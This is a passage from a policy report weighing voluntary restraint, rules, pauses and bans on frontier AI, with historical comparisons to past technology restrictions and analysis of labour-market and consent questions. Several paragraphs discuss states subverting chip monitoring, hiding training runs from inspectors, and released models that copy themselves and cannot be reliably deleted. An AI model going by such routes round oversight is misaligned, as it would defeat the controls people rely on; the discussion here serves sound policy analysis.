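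Suppose the forbidden model would be worth 100 units to a state, and the punishment for an attempt that inspectors discover in time would be a loss of 50 units. The state would expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of discovery were above two-thirds. Inspectors would therefore deter the state with 100 chips but not the one with 1,000.

Better methods would undo this success. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years the 100 chips could train an equally capable model in about 129 days, and the chance of discovery would fall to about 22%. The agreement therefore has to limit research as well as hardware, although research is the hardest part to verify. Barnett argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a government's rivals might notice if it recruited many of them for a secret programme. Inspectors would lose that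 advantage once AI systems could do the research themselves.

If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that the power was disconnected. This is much easier to check, but it would shut down the existing AI services that the agreement is meant to protect.

### How the chance to act could disappear

A government may think a ban is premature in 2026 but still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett examines 15 developments that could make a later ban harder and judges whether they are reversible.

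| Could anyone reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Subversion of chip monitoring, growing influence of AI companies, refusal of international inspection, lack of deterrence |
| With difficulty | Spread of untracked chips, spread of chip production, training across many small sites, failure of research limits, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical changes |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, release of such a model, release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help |

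He gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what the next model will be able to do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is less cautious. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* cites his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which is one expert's judgment rather than a calculated estimate.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, which gives a rough idea of the timing. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 chips after about four years and a single chip after about ten and a half. At the fastest rate, it would take 1,000 chips after a little over a year and a single chip after less than three. These rates may not last, and some improvements may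 work only on large clusters. But the range is so wide that a government couldn't safely plan on having ten years.

A ban would suddenly become harder to enforce if someone created a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett concludes that a developer couldn't prove it had deleted them all.

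This is a problem for the Sanders and Casar bill, under which the government would destroy any superintelligence that a company built. The government could seize the known copies and imprison the people responsible, but neither it nor China could be sure that every copy was gone. A ban is much more useful if it prevents training than if it relies on destroying the system afterward.

Barnett's argument has weak points too. He assumes that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous" and so are safe to keep using. But he defines the term to include models that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that some models may already be close to meeting that definition. If they do meet it, monitoring large training runs is no longer enough. He also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need large amounts of computing power,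 and that the United States and China can bring their allies into an agreement. His institute favours strict limits on AI, so governments should ask chip specialists with no stake in the question to check his claims about what is feasible.

His case for preparing early doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will need a ban, and that it would then be worth 100 units. They have a 50% chance of being able to enforce it if they do nothing now, and an 80% chance if they prepare. Preparation is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 units, although governments will probably never use it. But preparation also makes it easier to impose a ban that nobody needs. If there is a 20% chance of that mistake whenever a ban is enforceable, and it would do 30 units of harm, the value of preparing falls by 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.8 units, to 4.2.

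Barnett recommends locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring devices and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Most of these steps would also help with a pause or with ordinary safety rules. He describes the costs as relatively small, but not all of them are. New chips would have to confirm their location to work, and governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. That would give more market power to the few companies that own large data centres.

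### Would the United States and China agree?

In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He may have meant AI in general, because he had just said that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Either way, he clearly opposed international regulation. The US government's own arrangements are voluntary. In June, Trump signed an order setting up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

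Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, but Amodei's version would have kept the United States ahead. Trump opposes limits, and the United States has not offered China an equal ban, so it is hard to predict how China would react to one.

Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development, and compares this to the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow intrusive inspections now, but thinks fear of a catastrophe could persuade them. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed such inspections at nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Chips are harder to control than warheads in one respect, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running models for customers.

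A narrower agreement might be possible sooner. Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with limited rules no government would oppose, such as a worldwide ban on making biological weapons with AI. Such a ban would do little to prevent superintelligence, but it would give governments some practice in sharing information about AI. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to promote an international ban.

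If no agreement follows, a permanent American ban would give Chinese developers time to catch up, whereas a six-month pause would probably end before they did. Raus argues that China wouldn't comply and that a ban would leave Americans with weaker defences against cyberattacks. Miotti agrees that an American ban can't work alone, and says the United States and its allies must also deter other countries from building superintelligence.

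The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls. The sponsors' summary does not make the ban conditional on the success of these efforts. If negotiations failed, Congress would have to choose between repealing the ban and letting Chinese developers take the lead. Congress could reduce this risk by making the ban provisional, with a vote after two years on whether the talks had made enough progress to justify continuing it.

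Deterrence could also be dangerous. Barnett writes that stopping a country from breaking an agreement might, in extreme cases, require military force. Force against a small country might resemble past attacks on nuclear facilities, but against China or the United States it could start a nuclear war. An estimate of a ban's benefits should subtract that risk from the risk the ban removes.

### The price of permanence

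A permanent ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence, which a delay only postpones. Suppose AI has probability p of destroying everything, and otherwise makes life k times as good as it is now. A permanent ban is better than launching if p is greater than 1 − 1/k. If AI would make life 10% better, the ban is justified at any risk above about 9%. If it would make life twice as good, the risk has to be above 50%.

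A ban that passes this test may still last too long. Suppose life continuing forever as it is now has a value of 1, and AI would double that value but carries a 60% risk of extinction today. Launching now is worth 0.8, so a permanent ban, worth 1, is better. But if safety research lowered the risk to 2% within 20 years, a ban that ended then would be worth about 1.53 at a 3% discount rate. The best policy depends on whether the risk will ever fall. Miotti writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce it. If Miotti is right, little is lost by making the ban permanent.

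Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that a ban could block tools people need against other dangers. For example, an AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and AI might help prevent asteroid strikes or runaway climate change.

The usual reply is that narrow AI and existing systems would stay legal. This holds where a specialised system can do the job, and the freeze would not cover a medical model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. In Jones's model, the case for banning superintelligence becomes much stronger if narrower systems can extend lives instead. But the reply doesn't fully answer the vaccine example, because a model that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines may also be able to help design weapons, a capability the bill would forbid. Legislators would have to let approved laboratories use such models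 under supervision, or accept that the ban would prevent some medical progress.

Inspectors enforcing a ban could at first watch a few companies and large data centres, but as training methods improved, they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns that indicate training across several sites, and that intelligence agencies could search for secret projects. Researchers would have to answer regular questions about their work. Some couldn't publish their findings, a restriction that would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States. If a single home computer could eventually train a forbidden model, enforcing the ban would require watching almost everyone.

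The officials in charge would have a great deal of power over the industry. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year, and the department could revoke a company's charter. A president could use this power to punish a company that criticised the government or to protect one that supported it. Court review and published reasons would reduce that risk, as they would with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The bill should also specify whether its ban on any "person or entity" covers the armed forces. If the ban doesn't cover them, the government could build the system it forbids to everyone else, and rival countries would have good reason not to trust the ban.

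Repealing a ban is difficult even if the evidence changes. Congress would have to pass the repeal, and the president would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode a veto. Withdrawing from a treaty could restart the race to build advanced AI. A ban may also prevent people from learning that it is no longer needed, since researchers couldn't build the forbidden systems and would face limits on related work.

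The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition that would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so strictly it proposed a conditional pause rather than a ban. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

Both conditions for lifting the prohibition need a measure and someone to apply it. A poll or referendum could show public support. Scientific consensus is harder to establish because experts' estimates of the danger differ widely. If consensus required nine out of ten experts to agree, just over a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. Under a simple majority rule, the prohibition might end while almost half of them still expected a disaster.

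OpenAI's proposed cap would rise in stages as safeguards improved, so researchers could study each new level before deciding on the next. They could not gather that evidence under a complete ban. But the cap would also let developers move gradually towards the system that Sanders wants to forbid, and a mistake at any stage could create a model that nobody can reliably delete.

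## What did earlier pauses and bans on technologies cost?

No government has imposed a general pause or ban on frontier AI, and the voluntary pauses of 2026 were too short for anyone to measure their effect on welfare. Scientists and governments have restricted other technologies for much longer, and economists have estimated what some of those restrictions cost. These cases show when restrictions tend to hold and what people lose because of them, though they can't show how dangerous AI is.

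### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). They were most worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting genes from viruses that cause cancer. The group had no legal power over anyone, but there is no record of a laboratory breaking the pause.

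The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. For riskier work, for example, researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar precautions a condition of its grants. It relaxed them a few years later, after the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared.

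The pause probably did little harm. Human insulin made by modified bacteria reached patients in 1982. Even if the pause delayed it by the full seven months, most people with diabetes could use animal insulin in the meantime.

The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no company had a product to sell yet. It also helped that the letter proposed an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed, whereas the 2023 letter on AI proposed no such meeting.

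The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects at first, though the NIH later exempted many of them. It ended after 38 months, in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review before funding such experiments.

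The funding pause held, but it didn't cover money from private funders or foreign governments. Scientists and officials still argue about whether it should have covered coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the NIH helped to pay for. The question is hard partly because researchers can't always predict whether a change will make a virus more dangerous. AI developers have the same problem with changes to their models.

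Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm this pause did or prevented, because nobody knows whether one of the stopped projects would have led to a better vaccine or a laboratory accident. Both pauses ended, which is some evidence against Matthew Barnett's fear that a pause on AI would become permanent. But they restricted only a few experiments, and the people who wanted them to end had more influence than those who wanted them to continue.

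### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and planned to close the rest by the end of 2022. It closed the last three in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced without the closures. They found that nuclear plants produced 38% less electricity than they otherwise would have. Most of the replacement electricity came from coal plants, and some came from gas plants and imports. They estimated that the closures raised wholesale electricity prices by 3.9% and carbon dioxide emissions from power plants by 13%.

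The air pollution did more damage than the higher prices. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the pollution caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year and that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year in total. Their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by about half when they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. The figure of 1,100 deaths is therefore probably a high estimate.

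The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. Fukushima may cost Japan $330 billion to $750 billion over 40 years. To justify a cost of $12 billion a year, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would together need to have had a 1.6% to 3.6% chance each year of causing an accident that expensive. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors were equally dangerous, there would be about one Fukushima every year. Even if the closures cost only €3 billion a year, there would have to be one every two to five years to justify them. There have been two accidents on that scale since the 1950s, Chernobyl and Fukushima. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany might cost more, but it would have to cost many times more for the avoided risk to justify the closures.

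Even so, 81% of respondents in a 2015 survey supported the phase-out. It was expensive mainly because coal replaced so much of the nuclear power. If wind and solar had replaced all of it, few people would have died from the change.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Strict approval rules for genetically modified crops and strong opposition kept Golden Rice off the market, though no government banned it by name. India still hasn't approved it. The Philippines did in 2021, but a court stopped its cultivation in 2024.

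India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life between 2002 and 2012 because of the delay to Golden Rice, according to Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. Without the 3% discount rate used in that estimate, the loss is about 2 million years.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much harm the Indian government must have expected from the rice for waiting to make sense. In their model, introducing the rice immediately is worth $2.76 billion minus the expected harm. Waiting about ten years for better information is worth $1.07 billion, because there is a 50% chance that the fears prove groundless and the rice can then be introduced. Waiting is therefore better only if the expected harm exceeds about $1.7 billion, which is 85 times the cost of running the programme. They found no good evidence of such harm, so they concluded that political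 pressure explained the delay.

Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready in 2002, which is doubtful. The first version contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while later ones contain up to 35. Researchers also had to breed the trait into varieties local farmers would want to grow. If a useful variety would have taken until 2007 even without the special rules, regulation caused only about half the ten-year delay.

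Some critics reject the comparison. EcoNexus (2003), a research group critical of genetic engineering, called the rice a diversion from cheap measures that could improve people's diets almost immediately. The Institute of Agriculture and Trade Policy's *Missing the story on Golden Rice* argues that the real dispute is about who controls the technology and what farmers can grow. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of children who lack vitamin A. On diets, Wesseler and Zilberman reply that other remedies had been available for years without solving the problem. Their response to critics, *Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2017), maintains that bad regulation caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

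### Slower drug approval after 1962

Of these cases, the US drug reforms of 1962 are the closest to mandatory rules for AI. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. Congress also required them to prove that it worked, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over clinical trials, and removed the 180-day limit on FDA reviews. The requirement to prove that a drug works is still in force.

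Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70, after the 1962 Drug Amendments. Using earlier data on the size of the drug market, he predicted that 41 new drugs a year would have been introduced without the law. The law therefore appeared to explain the whole fall, or about 200 fewer new drugs over eight years. A comparison with Britain is consistent with this, since the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

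Patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were all useless, so Peltzman estimated how much people would have valued those drugs and subtracted the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. In the American market of 2017, worth about $324 billion, such a tax would come to $16–32 billion a year, though the old percentage may no longer apply.

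Peltzman's calculation leaves out the law's effect on drug safety and any gains in medical knowledge, and his prediction relies on only 15 years of data. Greene and Podolsky (2012) point out that the reforms laid the groundwork for the modern system of clinical trials, which has helped doctors learn which treatments work. *Public Policy and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Grabowski, 1982) mentions pressures on drug research other than regulation, including shorter effective patents and the growing use of generics (cheaper copies of existing drugs). But these gradual changes don't explain a sudden fall in 1963 very well, so the law probably did prevent many new drugs, though how much patients lost as a result is less certain.

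*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) largely supports Peltzman and adds two recent examples. From 2017 the FDA approved generic drugs faster, at 73 a month instead of 54, and prescription drug prices began to fall relative to other prices. In 2020 it approved Covid-19 vaccines unusually quickly, with enormous benefits for health and the economy. Mulligan also notes that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested ones that the FDA doesn't control. Similarly, if the law held back the safest AI models along with the rest, some users might turn to less safe models from abroad.

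Other studies show that fast reviews can do harm. Since 1992 the FDA has had deadlines for its reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were three times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times. The researchers found no sign that these drugs were unusually risky to begin with, so the rush is a likely cause. An AI regulator with fixed deadlines and too few staff could likewise approve unsafe systems.

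A country that waits can also learn from countries that don't. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, found that the longer a drug had been on sale abroad before US approval, the fewer problems it caused in the United States. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA was still reviewing it when evidence of the harm arrived from Europe. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA would probably have approved the drug eventually, even under the 1962 rules. If so, the delay protected American children because it gave time for evidence of harm to children elsewhere to emerge. A country that delayed AI could learn about fraud or job losses in the same way, though not about extinction.

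### Two worldwide bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful ban on this list, phased out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

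The ban was much cheaper because manufacturers found other chemicals that did the same jobs. Richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change. The treaty allowed exceptions where no replacement existed yet, such as for some asthma inhalers. One popular group of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

The ban was also relatively easy to monitor, because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and scientists can measure them far from their source. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

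The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992.

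The Biological Weapons Convention may still have discouraged other countries, and its members gave up little because it allows peaceful research. But it didn't stop the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so for years it kept to a limit that its main rival was secretly breaking. An attempt to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

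### How similar is AI?

| Technology | Who had to comply | Could outsiders see a breach? | What could people use instead? | Main benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of specialist laboratories | Partly, through colleagues and publications | Other experiments | A few months of research |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientists with US funding | Yes in funded projects, not elsewhere | Less risky experiments | Unknown |
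| German nuclear power | Four large companies | Yes | Mainly coal | Electricity with little air pollution |
| Golden Rice | Seed developers and farmers | Usually | Supplements and other food | Up to 1.4 million healthy life years in India |
| New drugs in the US | Drug companies | Usually | Older drugs | About 25 new drugs a year, some of them ineffective |
| CFCs | Every country, but few producers | Yes, by measuring the air | Other chemicals | Very little |
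| Biological weapons | Every government | Rarely | Other weapons | Very little |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies at first | Often not, if training is secret | Existing and narrower models | Possibly very large |

AI is most like CFCs in having few producers, at least until better methods let smaller groups train dangerous models. It is closer to biological weapons in how hard a breach would be to detect, because a forbidden training run can pass for ordinary computing, just as a Soviet weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine factory. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is a strong reason not to rely on a signed treaty alone.

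A restriction that covers less leaves people with better substitutes. A ban on superintelligence alone, for example, would still let them use existing and narrower models. The German case shows that analysts should ask what people will actually use instead, because a dangerous replacement can kill more people than the original technology.

The benefits and commercial interests at stake in advanced AI are much larger than they were for CFCs or for recombinant DNA in 1974. CFCs were one product among many for the large chemical companies that made them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on advanced AI. This makes the Asilomar pause weak evidence that AI companies would keep to a long voluntary pause, though it supports a short one with a set date for agreeing on rules.

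### Why the costs are easier to see

When a restriction works, the harm it prevents never happens, so researchers can't count it. They can estimate the lost benefits more easily, by looking at countries that allowed the technology or at what people used instead. This makes restrictions look worse than they are, especially if they guard against rare disasters.

Suppose a country adopts a restriction that causes 500 deaths a year but removes a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. On average, the restriction saves a net 500 lives a year. But there is a 90% chance that even without it, no disaster would have happened in the first ten years. In that case, a researcher who compared the country with a similar one that had no restriction would find 5,000 extra deaths and no lives saved.

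Good studies can reduce this problem. Jarvis and colleagues included the risk of nuclear accidents, which they could estimate from decades of experience with reactors. The ozone estimates rely on well-tested knowledge of chemistry and ultraviolet light. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, so researchers studying an AI pause could measure the effects of delayed medicines fairly well but would have to guess at the catastrophe the pause might have prevented.

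Regulators may have the opposite bias. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect public anger, but when patients die because a good drug arrived late, people usually don't connect the deaths to the delay. Officials therefore have a reason to delay too much, even if the published evidence exaggerates the net cost of delay. When nobody develops a product, its benefits can be as hard to see as its harms. Peltzman could count the missing drugs, but he couldn't identify the diseases they would have treated.

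The choice of cases adds another bias. Economists have more reason to study a restriction when they suspect it was a mistake, and few people calculate the cost of rules that seem obviously sensible. Golden Rice and the German reactors were already notorious when these studies appeared. A list of past technologies also can't include one that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it. Past fears that proved exaggerated are a reason to examine new ones carefully, but they can't show that the risk of extinction from AI is small.

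## Who gains and who loses under each option, and who should decide?

Germany's nuclear phase-out raised electricity bills slightly for many people and shortened the lives of some who breathed the extra coal smoke. A single total of these harms doesn't show that some people lost far more than others. Limits on AI would also help some people at the expense of others. The table assumes that each limit works as intended and that the ban covers only superintelligence.

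| Group | Voluntary restraint | Mandatory rules | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Little change unless all leading companies wait | Some new treatments slightly later | Later treatments, if these need newer models | Some treatments may never arrive |
| Workers in exposed jobs | Little change | Protection only if the rules cover AI at work | Protection from newer models, none from existing ones | Lasting protection from the most capable systems |
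| Users | Later access to one company's best models | Safer models, perhaps later and dearer | No new frontier models for a time | Existing and narrower models stay |
| Small and open-source developers | Time to catch up | Often exempt, but perhaps unable to publish powerful models | Time to catch up, until they reach the limit | A permanent ceiling |
| Leading companies and their investors | Customers may move to rivals | Higher costs, but less pressure from careless rivals | Slower growth and idle equipment | Loss of the largest hoped-for profits |
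| Poorer countries | No say in the decision | Safer imports, if the rules cover exports | Later benefits, more time to prepare | Depends on the terms of a treaty |
| People not yet born | Slightly lower risk of extinction | Lower risk if the checks work | Lower risk if people use the time well | Lowest risk if enforceable, but large benefits lost |

Not all patients depend on frontier models. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, according to Rost. About three-quarters were for radiology, most were narrow systems, and none used generative AI. A limit on frontier training would leave them all on sale. The patients with the most to lose are those who would die before the limit ended from a disease that only a much more capable system could cure.

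In poorer countries, how quickly treatments reach people may matter more than how quickly someone invents them. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996. By the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. If a cure designed by AI spread that slowly, paying to distribute it could save more Africans than inventing it a year earlier. But a pause would still delay when distribution could start.

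Testing rules could hurt open-source developers more than their size suggests. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a model that proved dangerous, they couldn't publish any model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy. This would also hurt clinics, universities and small firms that use open models because they can't afford the alternatives.

An investor's loss isn't always a loss to society. If Anthropic's caution moved $1 billion of profit to Google, Anthropic's shareholders would be poorer and Google's richer by the same amount. Under a pause that covered every company, some of the lost profit would come from services that nobody supplied, and that part would be a loss to society too.

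### Have young workers already lost out?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%).

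Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where people use it to help them do the work themselves.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. That explanation has weakened, since the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

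Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs people can do from home, where beginners are harder to supervise and train. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of hiring when analysed separately. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often to nearly nothing.

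Remote work could also explain the timing of the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. But remote work and AI may be connected causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then do.

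Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap survives when they allow for remote work. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns how many young people have jobs and the other the share of new hires who are junior. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

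Evidence from Europe is mixed too. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the German research institute ifo found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Ifo warns that a changing population and longer education may explain part of the fall. The EU agency Eurofound looked at all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and, proportionally, slightly more for those aged 30 to 49, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

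In Norway, *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (2026) found that since October 2022, private-sector employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. AI may have caused part of the American gap, particularly as the falls in employment are largest where it replaces tasks, but nobody has established how much.

Workers can also benefit. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with beginners gaining most. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows young workers falling behind older ones in customer service, among other occupations. A company can hire fewer beginners even if an AI assistant makes each one more productive.

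The gains from AI may go mainly to people who are already doing well. The European Training Foundation expects better-educated, higher-paid and mostly male workers to benefit more, while women, older workers and people in routine jobs face greater risks of exclusion. A high-paid programmer with savings may also recover from losing a job more easily than a clerk without savings. Scores of how exposed a job is to AI don't measure this ability to adapt, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* mentions work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups could adapt to such losses.

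### What a limit on training would leave unchanged

A pause on frontier training wouldn't bring back the missing junior jobs. Any effect AI has had on employment so far came from models that companies have already released, and businesses are still adopting them. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* reports on research showing that the use of AI at work is still far below what the technology could do.

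Suppose existing models could do 40% of the tasks in an occupation, but employers use them for only 15%. Use could more than double without any new model. A pause might speed up adoption, since developers with idle computers and no new product to sell could cut the price of existing models. A pause would also leave in place AI systems that set the pace of work or monitor employees.

A pause would do more for workers whose jobs today's models can't do. The time they gained would depend on the pause's design. The few months that Lifland's group expects from Amodei's speed limit won't help a 45-year-old accountant retrain, but several years might.

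Rules on the use of AI, wage insurance, and subsidies for employers that train beginners would all help people in exposed jobs more directly than limits on training AI models. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If remote work is the main cause, better supervision of young employees may be enough. A government could do all of this under any of the four options.

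### Risk without consent

Some objections to AI development don't depend on whether its total benefits exceed its total costs. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse, but AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. On this view, imposing the risk wrongs those people even if they can expect to benefit, just as a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without permission.

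Meaningful consent to the risks of AI would have to cover the whole course of development, because agreeing to one risk doesn't mean agreeing to a series of them. Häggström mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for AI development. If each new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases.

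The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that individual consent can't work for large projects. One person could stop any power station or vaccination campaign if everyone had a veto, but without vetoes people can't opt out, so it would be misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed a different standard, under which each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard, because the people endangered by cars also travel, receive deliveries and need ambulances.

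Frontier AI only partly meets this standard. A farmer in Kenya may benefit from better medicine, but she has no share in the companies' profits, no influence over their safety work and no promise that the medicine will reach her. Rules that gave her some of these things would strengthen the case for letting development continue.

The main reply is that delay also causes deaths that people haven't consented to. Bostrom makes this point by comparing the choice to surgery, since someone dying of a disease hasn't agreed to wait for a cure. So a legislature can't justify a long pause merely by saying that nobody consented to AI. But a surgical patient chooses for herself, while launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused it.

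Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A pause is harder to classify as either, because the government would be stopping others from attempting a rescue. Ambulances are a useful comparison, because a patient's need justifies some risk to others, but not unlimited risk. We let ambulances exceed the speed limit, since any of us might need one, but we don't let them drive through a crowded market at full speed, even if the patient might die.

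Contractualists try to compare such claims person by person. They hold that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect, as Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains. But they disagree about risk, and Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that what we owe to the victims of useful but risky activities depends on which version of contractualism we accept.

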